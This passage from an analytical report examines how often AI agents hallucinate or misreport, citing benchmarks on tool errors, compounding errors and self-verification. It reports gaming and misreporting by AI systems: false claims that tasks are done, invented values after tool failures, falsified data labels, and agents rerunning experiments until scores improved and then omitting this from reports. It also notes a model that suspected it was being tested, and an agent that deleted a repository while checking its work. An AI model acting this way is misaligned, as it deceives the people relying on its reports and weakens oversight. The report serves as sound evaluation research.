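Astra's result is the best evidence against the thesis that an agent can reach a near-zero rate only on narrow tasks whose output can be checked. Astra hallucinated in only two of 230 responses, even though about two-thirds of the financial requests call for analysis and no outside program screened the answers before delivery. Its answers were also useful, scoring 87.3 out of 100 for quality, about two points below the best agent. Other OpenAI models did nearly as well on the same harness. Together with Astra, they hallucinated in 19 of 920 responses, or about 2%.

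If a hallucination means an invented falsehood and near zero means 1% of responses, Astra's measured rate meets the target on broad tasks. The thesis would then need a stricter threshold or a wider definition of error.

A wider definition could raise the rate considerably. The auditor left about 100 of Astra's 7,380 claims unverified, and 13.5% of Astra's responses contained a claim that was either unverified or hallucinated. If one in ten of the unverified claims were false, up to 12 responses, or about 5%, would contain a hallucination. The true share may be much lower, because nearly all the untraceable claims that the auditor could settle were true. But claims that an auditor with web access can't confirm may be less reliable than those it can.

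Errors copied from sources are less of a concern for Astra than the definition alone suggests. The auditor also judged whether grounded claims were true, and refuted none of Astra's but 40 from Claude Opus 5.5 on Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness. However, the auditor could rely on the trace when a source looked trustworthy, so a convincing error could pass both stages.

Agents often repeat plausible errors from their tools. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) altered web search results to include a plausible wrong answer, such as Olaf Scholz as the current German chancellor. On average, 14 models repeated the wrong answer in 68.0% of the cases where it appeared. Four frontier models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, did so about half the time on a smaller set of questions. Real search results are wrong far less often, so these percentages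 don't predict the error rate in ordinary use. The financial audit would classify all of these repeated wrong answers as grounded.

The audit also does little to test whether an agent's conclusions follow from its facts. Across all 18 pairings, the responses failed 22% of the benchmark's criteria for explanation and reasoning, most often those about how events affect profits or prices. In one case, the auditor found no hallucination among the 68 claims in Kimi K3's comparison of a gold and silver fund with a gold ETF. But Kimi K3 also advised most individual investors to put 70% to 80% of their gold investment in the ETF, and the grader cut its score from 90 to 60 for recommending specific position sizes.

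## What new errors come with tools and long jobs?

An agent can make errors that a model answering from memory cannot. It can call a tool that doesn't exist, garble data that a tool returned correctly, or report a test it never ran. Software rejects many bad calls, and the agent can try again. Garbled data and false reports usually produce no error message, so they reach the user unless somebody checks the log of the agent's actions. Even rare errors add up in long jobs. An agent with a 99.9% chance of getting each step right has only a 37% chance of finishing 1,000 steps without an error.

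### Five errors of action

*Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate business software, has separate categories for several errors that arise only because a model acts. They include invented arguments (values the agent passes to a tool, such as a date or a customer number), false claims that a task is complete, and claimed actions that don't appear in the trace.

| Error | Example | What happens next |
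|---|---|---|
| Calling a tool or file that does not exist | A coding agent tries to import "env" from a module that contains only "Env" | The program stops with an error message |
| Inventing an argument | An agent makes up a customer number when it issues a refund | The system rejects the number, unless it belongs to another customer |
| Misreporting a result | A flight search returns a departure at 14:05, and the agent writes 15:05 | No error message |
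| Claiming "nothing found" | A stock database returns no usable value, and the agent reports that the item has sold out | No error message |
| Claiming a check or action that never happened | The agent says it compared Norvane's revenue with a press release it never opened | No error message |

Two broader schemes classify the same errors. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) classifies hallucinated actions by whether they contradict the task instructions, the record of the agent's past actions, or what the agent can currently observe, such as a web page. *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) groups errors by whether they began in planning, retrieval, reasoning, tool use or a mistaken message from the user. Its tool-use category covers skipped tools, wrong arguments, unnecessary calls and calls that conflict when they run at the same time.

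One case from MIRAGE-Bench shows how the schemes differ. An agent had to message several colleagues about their passwords. After writing to Mike Chen, it tried to open a chat with Mark Johnson but added an extra argument to the click command, and the page stayed on Mike's chat. The agent then sent Mark's password to Mike.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the bad click to unfamiliarity with the software and don't count it as a hallucination. They do count the message as one, because the agent proceeded as if it had left Mike's chat when the page still showed it. AgentHallu instead attributes the failure to the earliest step whose correction would have produced the right result, which here is the click. A developer who wants to improve the agent needs to know about the click, but checking the recipient before sending would be enough to protect Mark's password.

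Finding the faulty step is hard even with the full trace. Liu and colleagues gave 13 models traces with an average of 7.6 steps. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, located the faulty step in 41.1% of cases, compared with 8.7% for random guessing. For tool-use errors, the five proprietary models averaged 11.6%, and the best of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reached 19.4%. Longer traces were harder. GPT-5 found the step in 40.3% of traces with up to five steps, but in only 23.9% of those with eleven or more.

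The researchers had removed every trace on which four models agreed, so these scores are lower than they would be on ordinary traces. Human annotators initially agreed on the step in only 77.9% of cases, so the right answer was not always obvious. Models from late 2026 would probably do better, but these results are a reason not to assume that a second model can explain where a long job went wrong.

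### Calls that fail

Many successful jobs contain hallucinated tool calls. *StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,398 publicly available runs in which a coding agent tried to fix reported software problems. It counted a call as hallucinated if the agent assumed something untrue about its working environment, such as the existence of a missing file. At least one such call occurred in 43.9% of all runs and in 32.3% of the successful ones. About 8% of all calls were hallucinated, and most of these involved a wrong file path or a missing Python module or function.

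In the successful runs, the agent called something that didn't exist, read the error message, and still solved the problem. Because a run can contain several hallucinated calls and end in a correct result, errors in the process have to be counted separately from errors that reach the user. The 43.9% is therefore not comparable with Astra's 0.9% on financial requests, which counts false statements in the final response.

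When an agent recovered from a failed tool call, it typically needed three more steps and about 22,400 tokens, the word fragments that models process. In 30.3% of the episodes that Shan and colleagues traced, the agent never successfully retried the call.

The 43.9% also depends on the sample. About four-fifths of the runs had failed, because Shan and colleagues kept at most one failed and one successful run for each software problem. The collection also isn't a sample of current frontier models. The search for hallucinated calls started from error messages, so it couldn't find invented arguments that the software accepted. For example, if an agent issues a refund using a made-up customer number that belongs to a real customer, the refund goes through and the trace shows a successful call.

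Some bad calls seem to come from a habit, learned in training, of calling certain tools. Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested two small open models in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*. The models chose a wrong or unavailable tool for 19% and 23% of requests. When the researchers replaced the right tool with an equivalent one under a different name, the rates rose to 48% and 50%. When they removed the list of tools and asked six models the same question ten times, the most common tool name made up 61% to 78% of the answers on average, depending on the model.

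Frontier models probably make far fewer of these errors, but the effect suggests that a test with familiar tools can understate the error rate with a company's own tools. Qi and colleagues also tried five methods for reducing bad calls. Each helped with the original tools, but none lowered the average error rate across six versions of the tool list.

A harness can block many invalid calls before they run by checking whether the file or tool exists, but this check cannot detect whether the agent later misreports the result of a valid call.

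### Correct data, wrong table

A model can give the user wrong data even when a tool returns the right data, because the model often retypes the results. *Structured Hallucination in Tool-Using Agents* (Hoang, listed at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML) measured this with 50 queries to an AI travel agent. In the three formats that required the model to write out the flights, 11% to 13% of table cells counted as corrupted. The model changed times, shortened names and dropped rows without any error message. When software sent the same data straight to the user's screen, every value was guaranteed to be correct.

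The follow-up, *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count* (Hoang, 2026), compared two versions of the agent over 24 conversations, in which a user might, for example, ask to see only afternoon departures. In one version, the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, kept the whole table in its context, picked out the matching flights and retyped them. In the other, the model only translated the request into filter settings, and a program applied them to the stored data.

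| | Model retypes the table | Program delivers the table |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that were fully correct | 45.7% | 92.3% |
| Average share of fields that were correct | 82.7% | 98.2% |
| Fully correct, table of 5 rows | 83% | 100% |
| Fully correct, table of 100 rows | 6% | 100% |

The top two rows cover all the conversations, and the bottom two come from a separate test that changed only the length of the table. One missing row was enough to make an answer wrong. This strict scoring is reasonable because a traveler would never learn about the missing flight, but it makes the 45.7% look worse than the share of correct fields.

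Better models could handle longer tables. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy collapsed before tables reached 10 rows, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's held up to about 198 rows, and current frontier models can presumably go further. But errors still become common with a stronger model once the table is long enough, whereas a program that copies the data makes no copying errors at any length. The remaining errors in the version that used the program came from misunderstood requests, which gave the user the wrong selection of real flights. Hoang works for the company that runs the travel agent, but the comparison used the same stored search results and the same model for both versions.

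### "Nothing found"

Suppose an agent searches a court database for lawsuits against Norvane. The database is partly offline and returns an empty list, so the agent writes that Norvane faces no lawsuits. The trace seems to support that answer, because an empty list from a broken search looks the same as one from a search that worked.

In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested what a model does when a tool returns nothing usable. They asked for exact values, such as an account balance, and required the model to call a tool that always failed. Their main analysis covers 688 requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They counted an answer as dishonest if the model invented a value, passed on an unusable one, read missing data as zero or "none", or gave a false reason for declining.

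| What the tool returned | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|
| An error status, such as a timeout | 0.0% |
| "OK", with the value cut off | 3.5% |
| "OK", with an empty result | 8.1% |
| "OK", with an unreadable value | 23.3% |
| "OK", with the value replaced by "[REDACTED]" | 45.3% |

The two highest rates overstate the danger to users. An answer that gives the balance as "#Zx!!" counts as dishonest, but any reader can see that something went wrong. When the model reports an empty result as "zero in stock", the error is harder to notice, although this happened less often.

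The easiest remedy is to make the tool return an error when it fails. In this test, the model always reported the failure honestly when the offline database returned an error. Instructions also helped. When Sethi and colleagues told the model to begin each answer with a line stating whether the retrieval had succeeded or failed, the overall rate of dishonest answers fell from 14.1% to 0.87%.

These rates are shares of failed calls, so their effect on users depends on how often tools fail silently. If that happens in one request out of 100, a 14.1% rate means about 0.14% of all requests get a dishonest answer, which alone exceeds the 0.1% threshold. With the extra instruction, the figure is about 0.009%.

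### False reports of work

An agent can report its own work falsely even when every tool worked. In OpenAI's coding test, Astra made a quarter as many false reports as GPT-5.6 Sol. The test also counts false claims about which tools are available and about work continuing in the background. Rates in ordinary use should be lower, because OpenAI chose tasks likely to elicit false reports and left out the instructions its products use to discourage them.

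The size of Astra's improvement is less certain when the search tool is missing. The system card's main text gives a tenfold difference between the two models, but the rates cited earlier, 77.8% and 1.6%, differ nearly fiftyfold. OpenAI revised some of its alignment tests after the launch, which may explain the discrepancy.

OpenAI also ran a larger simulation with less selective tasks. It took 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff's past work and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol continue them, while another model simulated the tools. A monitoring model then checked for misbehavior and flagged minor problems in 13.62% of tasks for Astra and 19.46% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's examples of minor problems include exaggerated claims of success, but the flags also cover other behavior and the monitor can be wrong, so 13.62% is not a rate of false reports. The result does show that a low rate of serious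 misbehavior, 0.063% for Astra in the same simulation, is a poor guide to how often an agent overstates what it has done.

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, found a much lower rate in a narrower test. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When the instructions explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause, Astra falsified none in 20,000 runs. But in about half of the samples at maximum reasoning effort, Astra's reasoning included the possibility that it was in a test. Apollo therefore considers the low rates weak evidence about how the model behaves elsewhere.

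Software can check some reports of work against the trace. If an agent writes that all tests passed, the trace should contain a call that ran the tests and a result showing they passed. A claim like "I reviewed the contract carefully" is harder to check, because the trace shows only that the agent opened the contract.

### How errors add up

Steps in a job add up in the same way as claims in a response. If errors are independent and the agent never repairs one, n steps that each succeed with probability p all succeed with probability p^n, which gives the 37% for 1,000 steps at 99.9%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find the longest job that has a chance s of finishing without an error:

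n = ln(s) / ln(p)

An agent that gets each step right 99.9% of the time has a 50% chance of finishing a job of about 693 steps without an error. For a 90% chance, the job can have only about 105 steps, and for a 99% chance, only about 10. Raising accuracy to 99.99% per step makes each of these limits about ten times as high.

Real agents repair some of their errors. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) identified 1,403 errors in 1,259 traces of agents operating websites and desktop programs. In one trace, an agent looking up flights typed the departure airport into the browser's address bar, noticed the mistake and went back to the airline's site. Agents repaired 54.8% of errors in a set of browser and desktop tasks and 32.8% in a separate set of web tasks, usually within two or three steps.

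If e is the error rate per step and r the share of errors the agent repairs, the chance that no unrepaired error remains after n steps is

(1 − e × (1 − r))^n

The table applies this formula to 1,000 steps with an error rate of 0.1% each.

| Share of errors repaired | Expected errors left | Chance that none are left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 37% |
| 32.8%, as in the web tasks | 0.67 | 51% |
| 54.8%, as in the browser and desktop tasks | 0.45 | 64% |
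| 90% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 99% |

Repairing half of the errors helps less than one might expect, because a single remaining error can spoil the job. In a study by Duan and colleagues, agents completed 60.0% of the tasks in which they repaired every error, 18.0% of those in which they repaired only some, and 20.6% of those in which they repaired none.

The measured repair rates may not apply to hallucinations in a current agent. Newer models repaired more on the browser and desktop tasks, where the rate was 65.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 45.6% for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a current agent might do better. But hallucinations may be harder to notice, because a wrong departure time in a table looks like any other time, while text in the wrong box is visible on the screen.

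The formula also assumes that repairs do no damage. Suppose a checker catches 90% of errors and the agent fixes 90% of those. The agent then repairs 81% of all errors, and the 1,000-step job has an 83% chance of ending without an error. Now suppose the checker also flags 1% of the correct steps, and the agent breaks 5% of those while trying to fix them. That adds about half an error per job, and the chance falls to 50%. When errors are rare, most steps are correct, so even a low rate of false alarms can cause more errors than the checker misses.

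### Learning from mistakes, or repeating them

The other doubtful assumption is that errors are independent. Sinha and colleagues tested it with a task that needs almost no knowledge or planning. The model received a list of words, each with a number, and had to keep a running total as words arrived one at a time. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But without reasoning before each answer, even the best of the first group, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

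The researchers then rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong. The more mistakes the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Larger models were almost perfectly accurate with a correct history, but they also became less accurate when it contained errors.

This effect doesn't change the chance that a job contains no errors, because it begins only after the first one. But once a job has one error, more are likely to follow. The effect may also partly explain why errors rise as some of HalluHard's conversations go on.

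Turning on reasoning removed the effect in the Qwen3 models that Sinha and colleagues tested. The models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. A later study, *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), found a related problem that was harder to remove. When 11 models worked from text that included failed attempts at a problem, their performance fell by 10% to 20%, and their new attempts tended to repeat the structure of the old errors. External feedback didn't eliminate the effect, and removing the failed attempts from the text helped only partly.

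A difference between the two tasks may explain the results. A model that reasons can recalculate a running total without using its earlier answers, but on a hard problem, a failed solution may lead the model to try the same approach again.

Mistakes that an agent has already repaired may have the opposite effect. In the traces that Duan and colleagues studied, agents that had recovered from one error went on to repair 76.0% of later errors of the same type, but only 47.5% of those of a different type. The agents may have reused a fix that worked, or some types of error may be easier to repair. The comparison can't separate the two explanations.

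Reasoning also let models complete many more steps in one answer. Sinha and colleagues looked for the longest sum that each model could get right at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If GPT-5's errors were independent, it made about one error every 10,000 steps, which is close to the strictest of the three thresholds. But the final answer could still be wrong up to a fifth of the time. Each step was also just a lookup and an addition, which an ordinary program could do without errors.

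### Twenty edits to one document

Errors accumulated much faster when the work was more varied. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models on editing real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, music notation and crystallography. Each edit had an exact reverse. For example, a model might split a ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merge them back in date order. A perfect model would restore the original, so comparing the result with the original measured the damage without a reference answer for every edit.

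| Model | Match with the original after 2 edits | After 20 edits | After 20 edits if each pair did as much damage as the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 73.1% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% | 56% |

The last column raises the first score to the tenth power, with one factor for each pair of edits. The actual scores are higher, so the damage slowed as the work went on. Perhaps the parts of a document that are hardest to reproduce are damaged early, and the rest survives. Even so, the three models lost about a quarter of the content on average, and nothing alerted the user.

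Each edit took place in a new session, so the models couldn't see their earlier conversation. The errors carried over in the document itself, much as a corrupted flight table in Hoang's travel agent became the starting point for the next request. An agent that starts a new session can therefore still build on errors in its old output, even though it no longer sees its old reasoning.

Laban and colleagues gave four models a basic harness that could read and write files and run code. After 20 edits, the models scored six points lower on average than they did without it. They mostly rewrote whole files instead of using code to change only the necessary parts. GPT-5.4, the best of the four, used code most often and lost the least, about three points. A better harness might well get better results.

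Python was the only field in which most of the models met the researchers' standard of a 98% match after 20 edits. The models could not run the code in the main experiment, so this success came from how well they handle Python on their own.

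## Does telling an agent to check its work make it reliable?

Telling an agent to check its work helps a little on average but doesn't make it reliable. In a 2026 trial with seven coding models, the instruction raised success rates by three to four percentage points when placed where it worked best, and the models still failed a quarter or more of the tasks. Review by a separate model helped more, but reviewers also miss many errors, partly because different models tend to make the same mistakes.

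### Four kinds of checking

"Verify your output" can mean at least four things. The table shows each one in the earlier example of the agent that calculated Norvane's revenue growth.

| Kind of check | How it works | Error it could catch | Error it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rereading | The model reads its draft again and looks for mistakes | A growth rate that contradicts the revenue figures beside it | The unsupported remark about orders in Asia, which sounds plausible |
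| Fresh questions | The model turns its claims into questions and answers them again | A founding year that comes out differently the second time | A false founding year that the model gives every time |
| Looking up evidence | The agent reopens a source, repeats a calculation or runs a test | Product revenue copied in place of total revenue | A preliminary revenue figure, if the agent goes back to the news story that gave it |
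| A second model | Another model, or the same one in a new session, reviews the draft | A misreading that the reviewer doesn't share | A misreading that both models make |

Rereading an answer or asking new questions about it gives the model no new information, so these checks work only if the model does better on a second attempt. Looking up a claim adds information if the agent finds a good source. A second model knows partly different things, and it can look up evidence if the harness gives it tools. An instruction that only says to verify lets the agent choose among these checks, and the agent may report a check it never made.

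### The arithmetic of a check

Three numbers determine how much any check helps. Let p be the error rate before the check, s the share of wrong outputs it catches, and f the share of good outputs it rejects by mistake. If the system withholds everything that fails, the error rate of the delivered outputs is

p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Suppose an agent writes 10,000 answers, 5% of them wrong, and a check rejects 90% of the wrong answers and 5% of the correct ones. Then 50 of the 500 wrong answers and 9,025 of the 9,500 correct ones pass the check. The user receives 9,075 answers, of which 0.55% are wrong.

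That meets the 1% threshold. With the same p and f, reaching 0.1% would require a check that catches about 98% of errors, and reaching 0.01% would require one that catches about 99.8%.

The check also has to reject wrong answers more often than right ones. If it rejected 90% of both, the error rate among the remaining answers would still be 5%, and the agent would withhold most of its answers.

Agents often revise a rejected answer instead of withholding it, which gives a much worse result unless the revisions are good. If the agent in the example fixes half of the errors that the check catches, spoils no correct answers and delivers every answer, 275 of the 10,000 answers (2.75%) are still wrong. That is five times the error rate when the system withholds rejected answers.

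Adding a second check of equal quality lowers the error rate from 0.55% to about 0.06%, but only if the two checks miss errors independently. If the second check catches a fifth of the errors the first missed, the rate is about 0.46%. Either way, the second check wrongly rejects another 5% of the good answers, and coverage falls from 91% to 86%.

### Early attempts at self-correction

*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) describes a well-known method for checking with fresh questions. The model drafts an answer, writes questions that would expose mistakes in the draft, answers them, and then revises the draft. In one version, it answers each question separately without seeing the draft, which keeps it from copying its earlier mistake.

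But the answers still come from the same model. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that, without outside data, the method can confirm a wrong answer, especially in fields such as engineering that need detailed, current information.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, 2023) found that the models of the time could not improve their performance on reasoning problems by correcting themselves without outside feedback. They recommended using such feedback where it exists, and cited work in which models corrected themselves better with code execution, search engines or calculators. They also argued that self-correction should have to beat simpler methods that use several answers, such as taking the most common one. Otherwise, a gain from extra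 attempts could look like a gain from checking.

That result describes models from 2023. Later models learned to reason at length before answering, and they recheck their work without being told to. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) found that this rechecking is frequent but corrects less and less as it continues. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that training even small models to judge solutions made them much more accurate at judging both their own and other models' solutions. The share of its own errors that a model catches should therefore rise as developers train for it.

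### Agents that already check

Telling an agent to check its work can't add much if it already does so. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, studied ten agents on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a computer. For each run, the researchers found when the agent first had a complete solution, recreated that state in a fresh environment, and scored it with the benchmark's official tests. They could then compare the result of the agent's own check with the official result.

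The agents checked 99.5% of their complete solutions, although the harness may have encouraged this. Most checks gathered evidence by running tests, inspecting files or querying the system, rather than just rereading the solution. But the checks detected only 61.4% of the wrong solutions, while passing 90.3% of the right ones. When a check found no error, the solution was right only 51.5% of the time.

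That last figure is so low partly because the tasks were hard. The other figures imply that about two-thirds of the first solutions were wrong. On easier work with an initial error rate of 5%, a check with the same rates would lower that rate to about 2.2%, assuming the system withheld everything that didn't pass.

The agents tried to repair failed solutions rather than withhold them, and they fixed 49.4% of the errors they had detected. Accuracy still rose by an average of 25.4 percentage points between the first complete solution and the final one. Luo and colleagues' results therefore support letting agents check and revise their work, but not trusting an answer because it passed the agent's own check.

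### What the instruction adds

In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the instruction. They tested seven coding models on selected tasks from Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. The instruction told the agent to run its finished work as a user would, inspect the output and fix any defects. They placed it either in the user's request or in the system prompt, the standing instructions the harness supplies.

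They compared this with stronger measures. In one, the harness rejected the agent's attempt to finish and prompted it to keep working. In another, a cheaper model, Qwen3.7-Plus, acted as a critic. It started with no memory of the job, ran its own checks on the result, and sent its findings to the agent so the agent could revise its work.

| Design | Success on Terminal-Bench | Success on SWE-bench | Cost relative to no added checking |
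|---|---|---|---|
| No added checking | 55.1% | 70.9% | 1 |
| Instruction in the user's request | 56.3% | 69.8% | 1.03 and 0.93 |
| Instruction in the system prompt | 58.4% | 74.9% | 1.08 and 0.94 |
| Harness rejects completion (best version) | 61.1% | 77.2% | about 1.5 to 1.8 |
| Separate critic (range of four versions) | 62.0% to 64.6% | 74.9% to 77.5% | 1.00 to 1.25 |

These figures are success rates, not hallucination rates, but they are relevant because an agent that declares a broken program finished has made a false statement about its work. Even with the best critic, the agent failed more than a third of the Terminal-Bench tasks.

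The instruction uses almost no extra resources, so it is worth including even though the average gain is small. The measured effect varied widely between models. Adding the instruction to the system prompt raised MiniMax-M2.5's success rate on SWE-bench by 12.6 points and lowered Qwen3.8-Max's by 2.3. Each model attempted at most 93 runs per benchmark, so differences of a few points between individual models may be due to chance.

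Checking can also break correct work. In one task, an agent had to set up a system that published files from a code repository. Without an instruction to check its work, Qwen3.7-Max checked it anyway and passed. With the instruction, it deleted the repository to prepare for another test, which removed a script the system needed, and it failed to restore everything afterwards. When asked to recheck its work, Kimi K2.7 Code failed the same task because it left its test content on the published pages.

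A harness can also run the check itself instead of asking the agent to do it. *Mingbird* (2026) describes a harness for small models that blocks the agent from finishing if, for example, tests fail or the final summary doesn't match the files. As a control, its developers gave Mingbird and three other harnesses the same written instruction to reread the task and verify every required file. Mingbird still scored 0.49 to 0.77 higher than the others. For scale, its full version scored 0.86 in a related test. The instruction did not close the gap, though the blocking may not explain all of it, because the harnesses differ in other ways too.

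The wording of an instruction also matters, at least for small models. *When to Rethink* (2026) compared five direct checking prompts with prompts that had a three-billion-parameter model write and answer its own verification questions. It concluded that an arbitrary instruction to check doesn't reliably produce useful checking. It was hard to give the model a dependable criterion for judging whether its first answer was right, and adding reasoning steps didn't provide one.

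### Mistakes that two models share

A second check is most useful when it catches what the first one missed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. For 71 models on one leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. For 349 models on another, it was 42%, compared with 13%.

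These figures don't prove that the models copied one another or learned from the same text, because some wrong answers are easy for anyone to fall for. The cause matters little to someone relying on a second model's opinion. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. Two frontier models from different companies may therefore be less independent than a user would expect.

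Suppose a checker answers each question itself and accepts the agent's answer if the two match. If it also fails on half of the questions the agent gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer as the agent in 60% of those cases, it accepts 30% of the agent's errors. If the agent's error rate is 5% before checking and the checker rejects 5% of correct answers, 1.6% of the accepted answers are wrong.

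*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested reviewers on longer work. Claude Opus 4.6 had produced 30 pieces of work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), each containing five planted errors. In the main comparison, one review by Opus in a new session found 56 of the 150 errors. A second Opus review found only 8 of the remaining 94. A review by GPT-5.4 found 29 of the same 94, which brought the total to 85, or 56.7%. If the Opus and GPT-5.4 reviews had missed errors independently, the expected total would have been about 64%.

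The next table shows how much a second check like this could help in the earlier example, where the first check catches 90% of errors and each check rejects 5% of good answers.

| Share of the first check's misses that the second catches | Error rate of delivered answers |
|---|---|
| No second check | 0.55% |
| 8.5%, as with a second Opus review | 0.53% |
| 20% | 0.46% |
| 31%, as with a GPT-5.4 review | 0.40% |
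| 90%, if equally good and independent | 0.06% |

Song's percentages give only a rough idea of the effect on another task. They depend on a program that matched the reviewers' findings to the planted errors, and nobody checked its matches by hand. Other runs of the same review found as few as 29 errors. The experiment also doesn't prove that a different model is better than a stronger one, because two GPT-5.4 reviews found nearly as many errors as one review by each model.

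Different models also raise different false alarms. Song attributed 187 of the 1,995 false alarms from other companies' models to gaps in the reviewer's knowledge. In 136 of these, the reviewer flagged one of the original model's tools or features as nonexistent. Such gaps can lead a reviewer that works from memory to reject a true statement, and an agent that trusts the reviewer may then replace the statement with a false one.

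That may be one reason separate reviewers don't always help. *Vestrum* (2026), which tried many harness designs on development tasks, found that a separate reviewer of finished work fixed none of the failures on hidden checks, introduced a new one and doubled the cost. According to its development record, agents that are told to always verify also start to second-guess correct answers. Zhang and colleagues' critics did better on average, perhaps because they could run the software and show the agent a specific failure.

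### Work without a test to run

For much of the work people want from agents, no test can settle whether the result is good. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks that its own staff do, and none of the models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in an October test, earlier models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones that call for judgment. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other models. It set their response length limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Comparing the report with the data would not have revealed the mistake, because the runs had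 failed as reported. A reviewer would have had to question how Astra set up the experiment.

Sometimes an agent has already identified the problem, so telling it to look for mistakes gives it no new information. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes another Epoch test, in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had to invent a better way of training models. When they made little progress, both repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. Both acknowledged in their working notes that this would inflate the results. Fable mentioned the repeats only in passing in its final report, and Sol left them out, so people had to check every result.

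### When checking works

The best case for self-checking comes from mathematics. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, had models solve the six problems of that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. They allowed no web search, code or other tools. Their system works as follows:

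1. The model writes a solution, with instructions to report a partial result instead of guessing if it can't find a full proof.
2. It reviews the solution and tries to improve it.
3. Under a separate prompt, the model acts as a verifier. It goes through the proof step by step and writes a report that separates critical errors from gaps in the argument.
4. In an optional step, the model reviews the report and deletes mistaken complaints.
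5. It revises the proof and sends it back to the verifier.
6. The system accepts a proof only if it passes the verifier five times, and it gives up on a proof that keeps failing.

With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 or GPT-5, the system solved five of the six problems. In a separate evaluation, each model wrote 32 solutions to every problem and chose the best one itself, and they scored only 31.6%, 21.4% and 38.1% respectively. MathArena, which tests models on mathematics contests, later ran the system with Gemini on a contest for university students. The system scored 94.5%, compared with 57.7% for Gemini alone.

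So a model can greatly improve its own work without outside evidence, which the 2023 findings gave no reason to expect. Part of the improvement came from additional reasoning. Gemini almost always used up its 32,768-token limit on the first attempt, and the review in step 2 gave it more tokens to continue the solution. The models in the comparison also had many attempts, but they could not build on earlier ones.

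Proofs also suit this kind of checking. A complete proof contains nearly everything needed to judge it, so a verifier can find a false step by reading closely. The claim that Norvane's growth came from orders in Asia contains no such evidence, so rereading it can't establish whether it is true. The verifier also listed specific faults for the model to fix, and the system could decline to answer.

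Successful reviews of software had a similar advantage, since a critic can demonstrate an error by running the program. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, Qwen3.7-Max translated a program from COBOL to Python, and the translation passed the agent's own tests. The critic then tried a subtraction with a negative result and found that the Python version wrote a minus sign where the original did not. The agent reproduced the error, fixed it and passed the benchmark's tests.

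Neither example shows how low checking can bring the error rate. Huang and Yang observed that their verifier seldom missed critical errors, but they did not measure how often it did. Too few proofs passed five times to estimate how often an accepted proof is wrong.

Running the same verifier five times helps only with errors it has some chance of detecting. If each pass independently catches a flawed proof half the time, about 3% of flawed proofs get through all five. But if a tenth of the flawed proofs contain an error the verifier never detects, about 13% get through, and more passes can't lower that below 10%.

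Zhang and colleagues found a similar slowdown when they repeated their critic's review on Terminal-Bench. Success rose from 62.7% with one round to 65.6% with two, but only to 66.1% with four.

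## Which tasks allow a near-zero rate?

A near-zero rate is realistic when a program can check every output against an exact statement of what the user needs and withhold any that fail. Formal proof comes closest to meeting this condition. Programs can also eliminate invented tool names and many false reports of work, but they don't remove wrong choices or bad reasoning. Open-ended research is furthest from meeting the condition, because nobody can fully specify what makes a research report correct.

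### Four conditions

Suppose someone asks an agent for two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051. The agent proposes 83 and 97, a program multiplies them and gets 8,051, and the system delivers the answer. If the agent had proposed 81 and 99, the program would have got 8,019 and withheld the answer. This task meets four conditions:

1. The specification captures what the user needs. Here, any pair of numbers that passes the multiplication is a right answer.
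2. A checker outside the model can decide whether an output meets the specification.
3. The system delivers nothing that fails the check.
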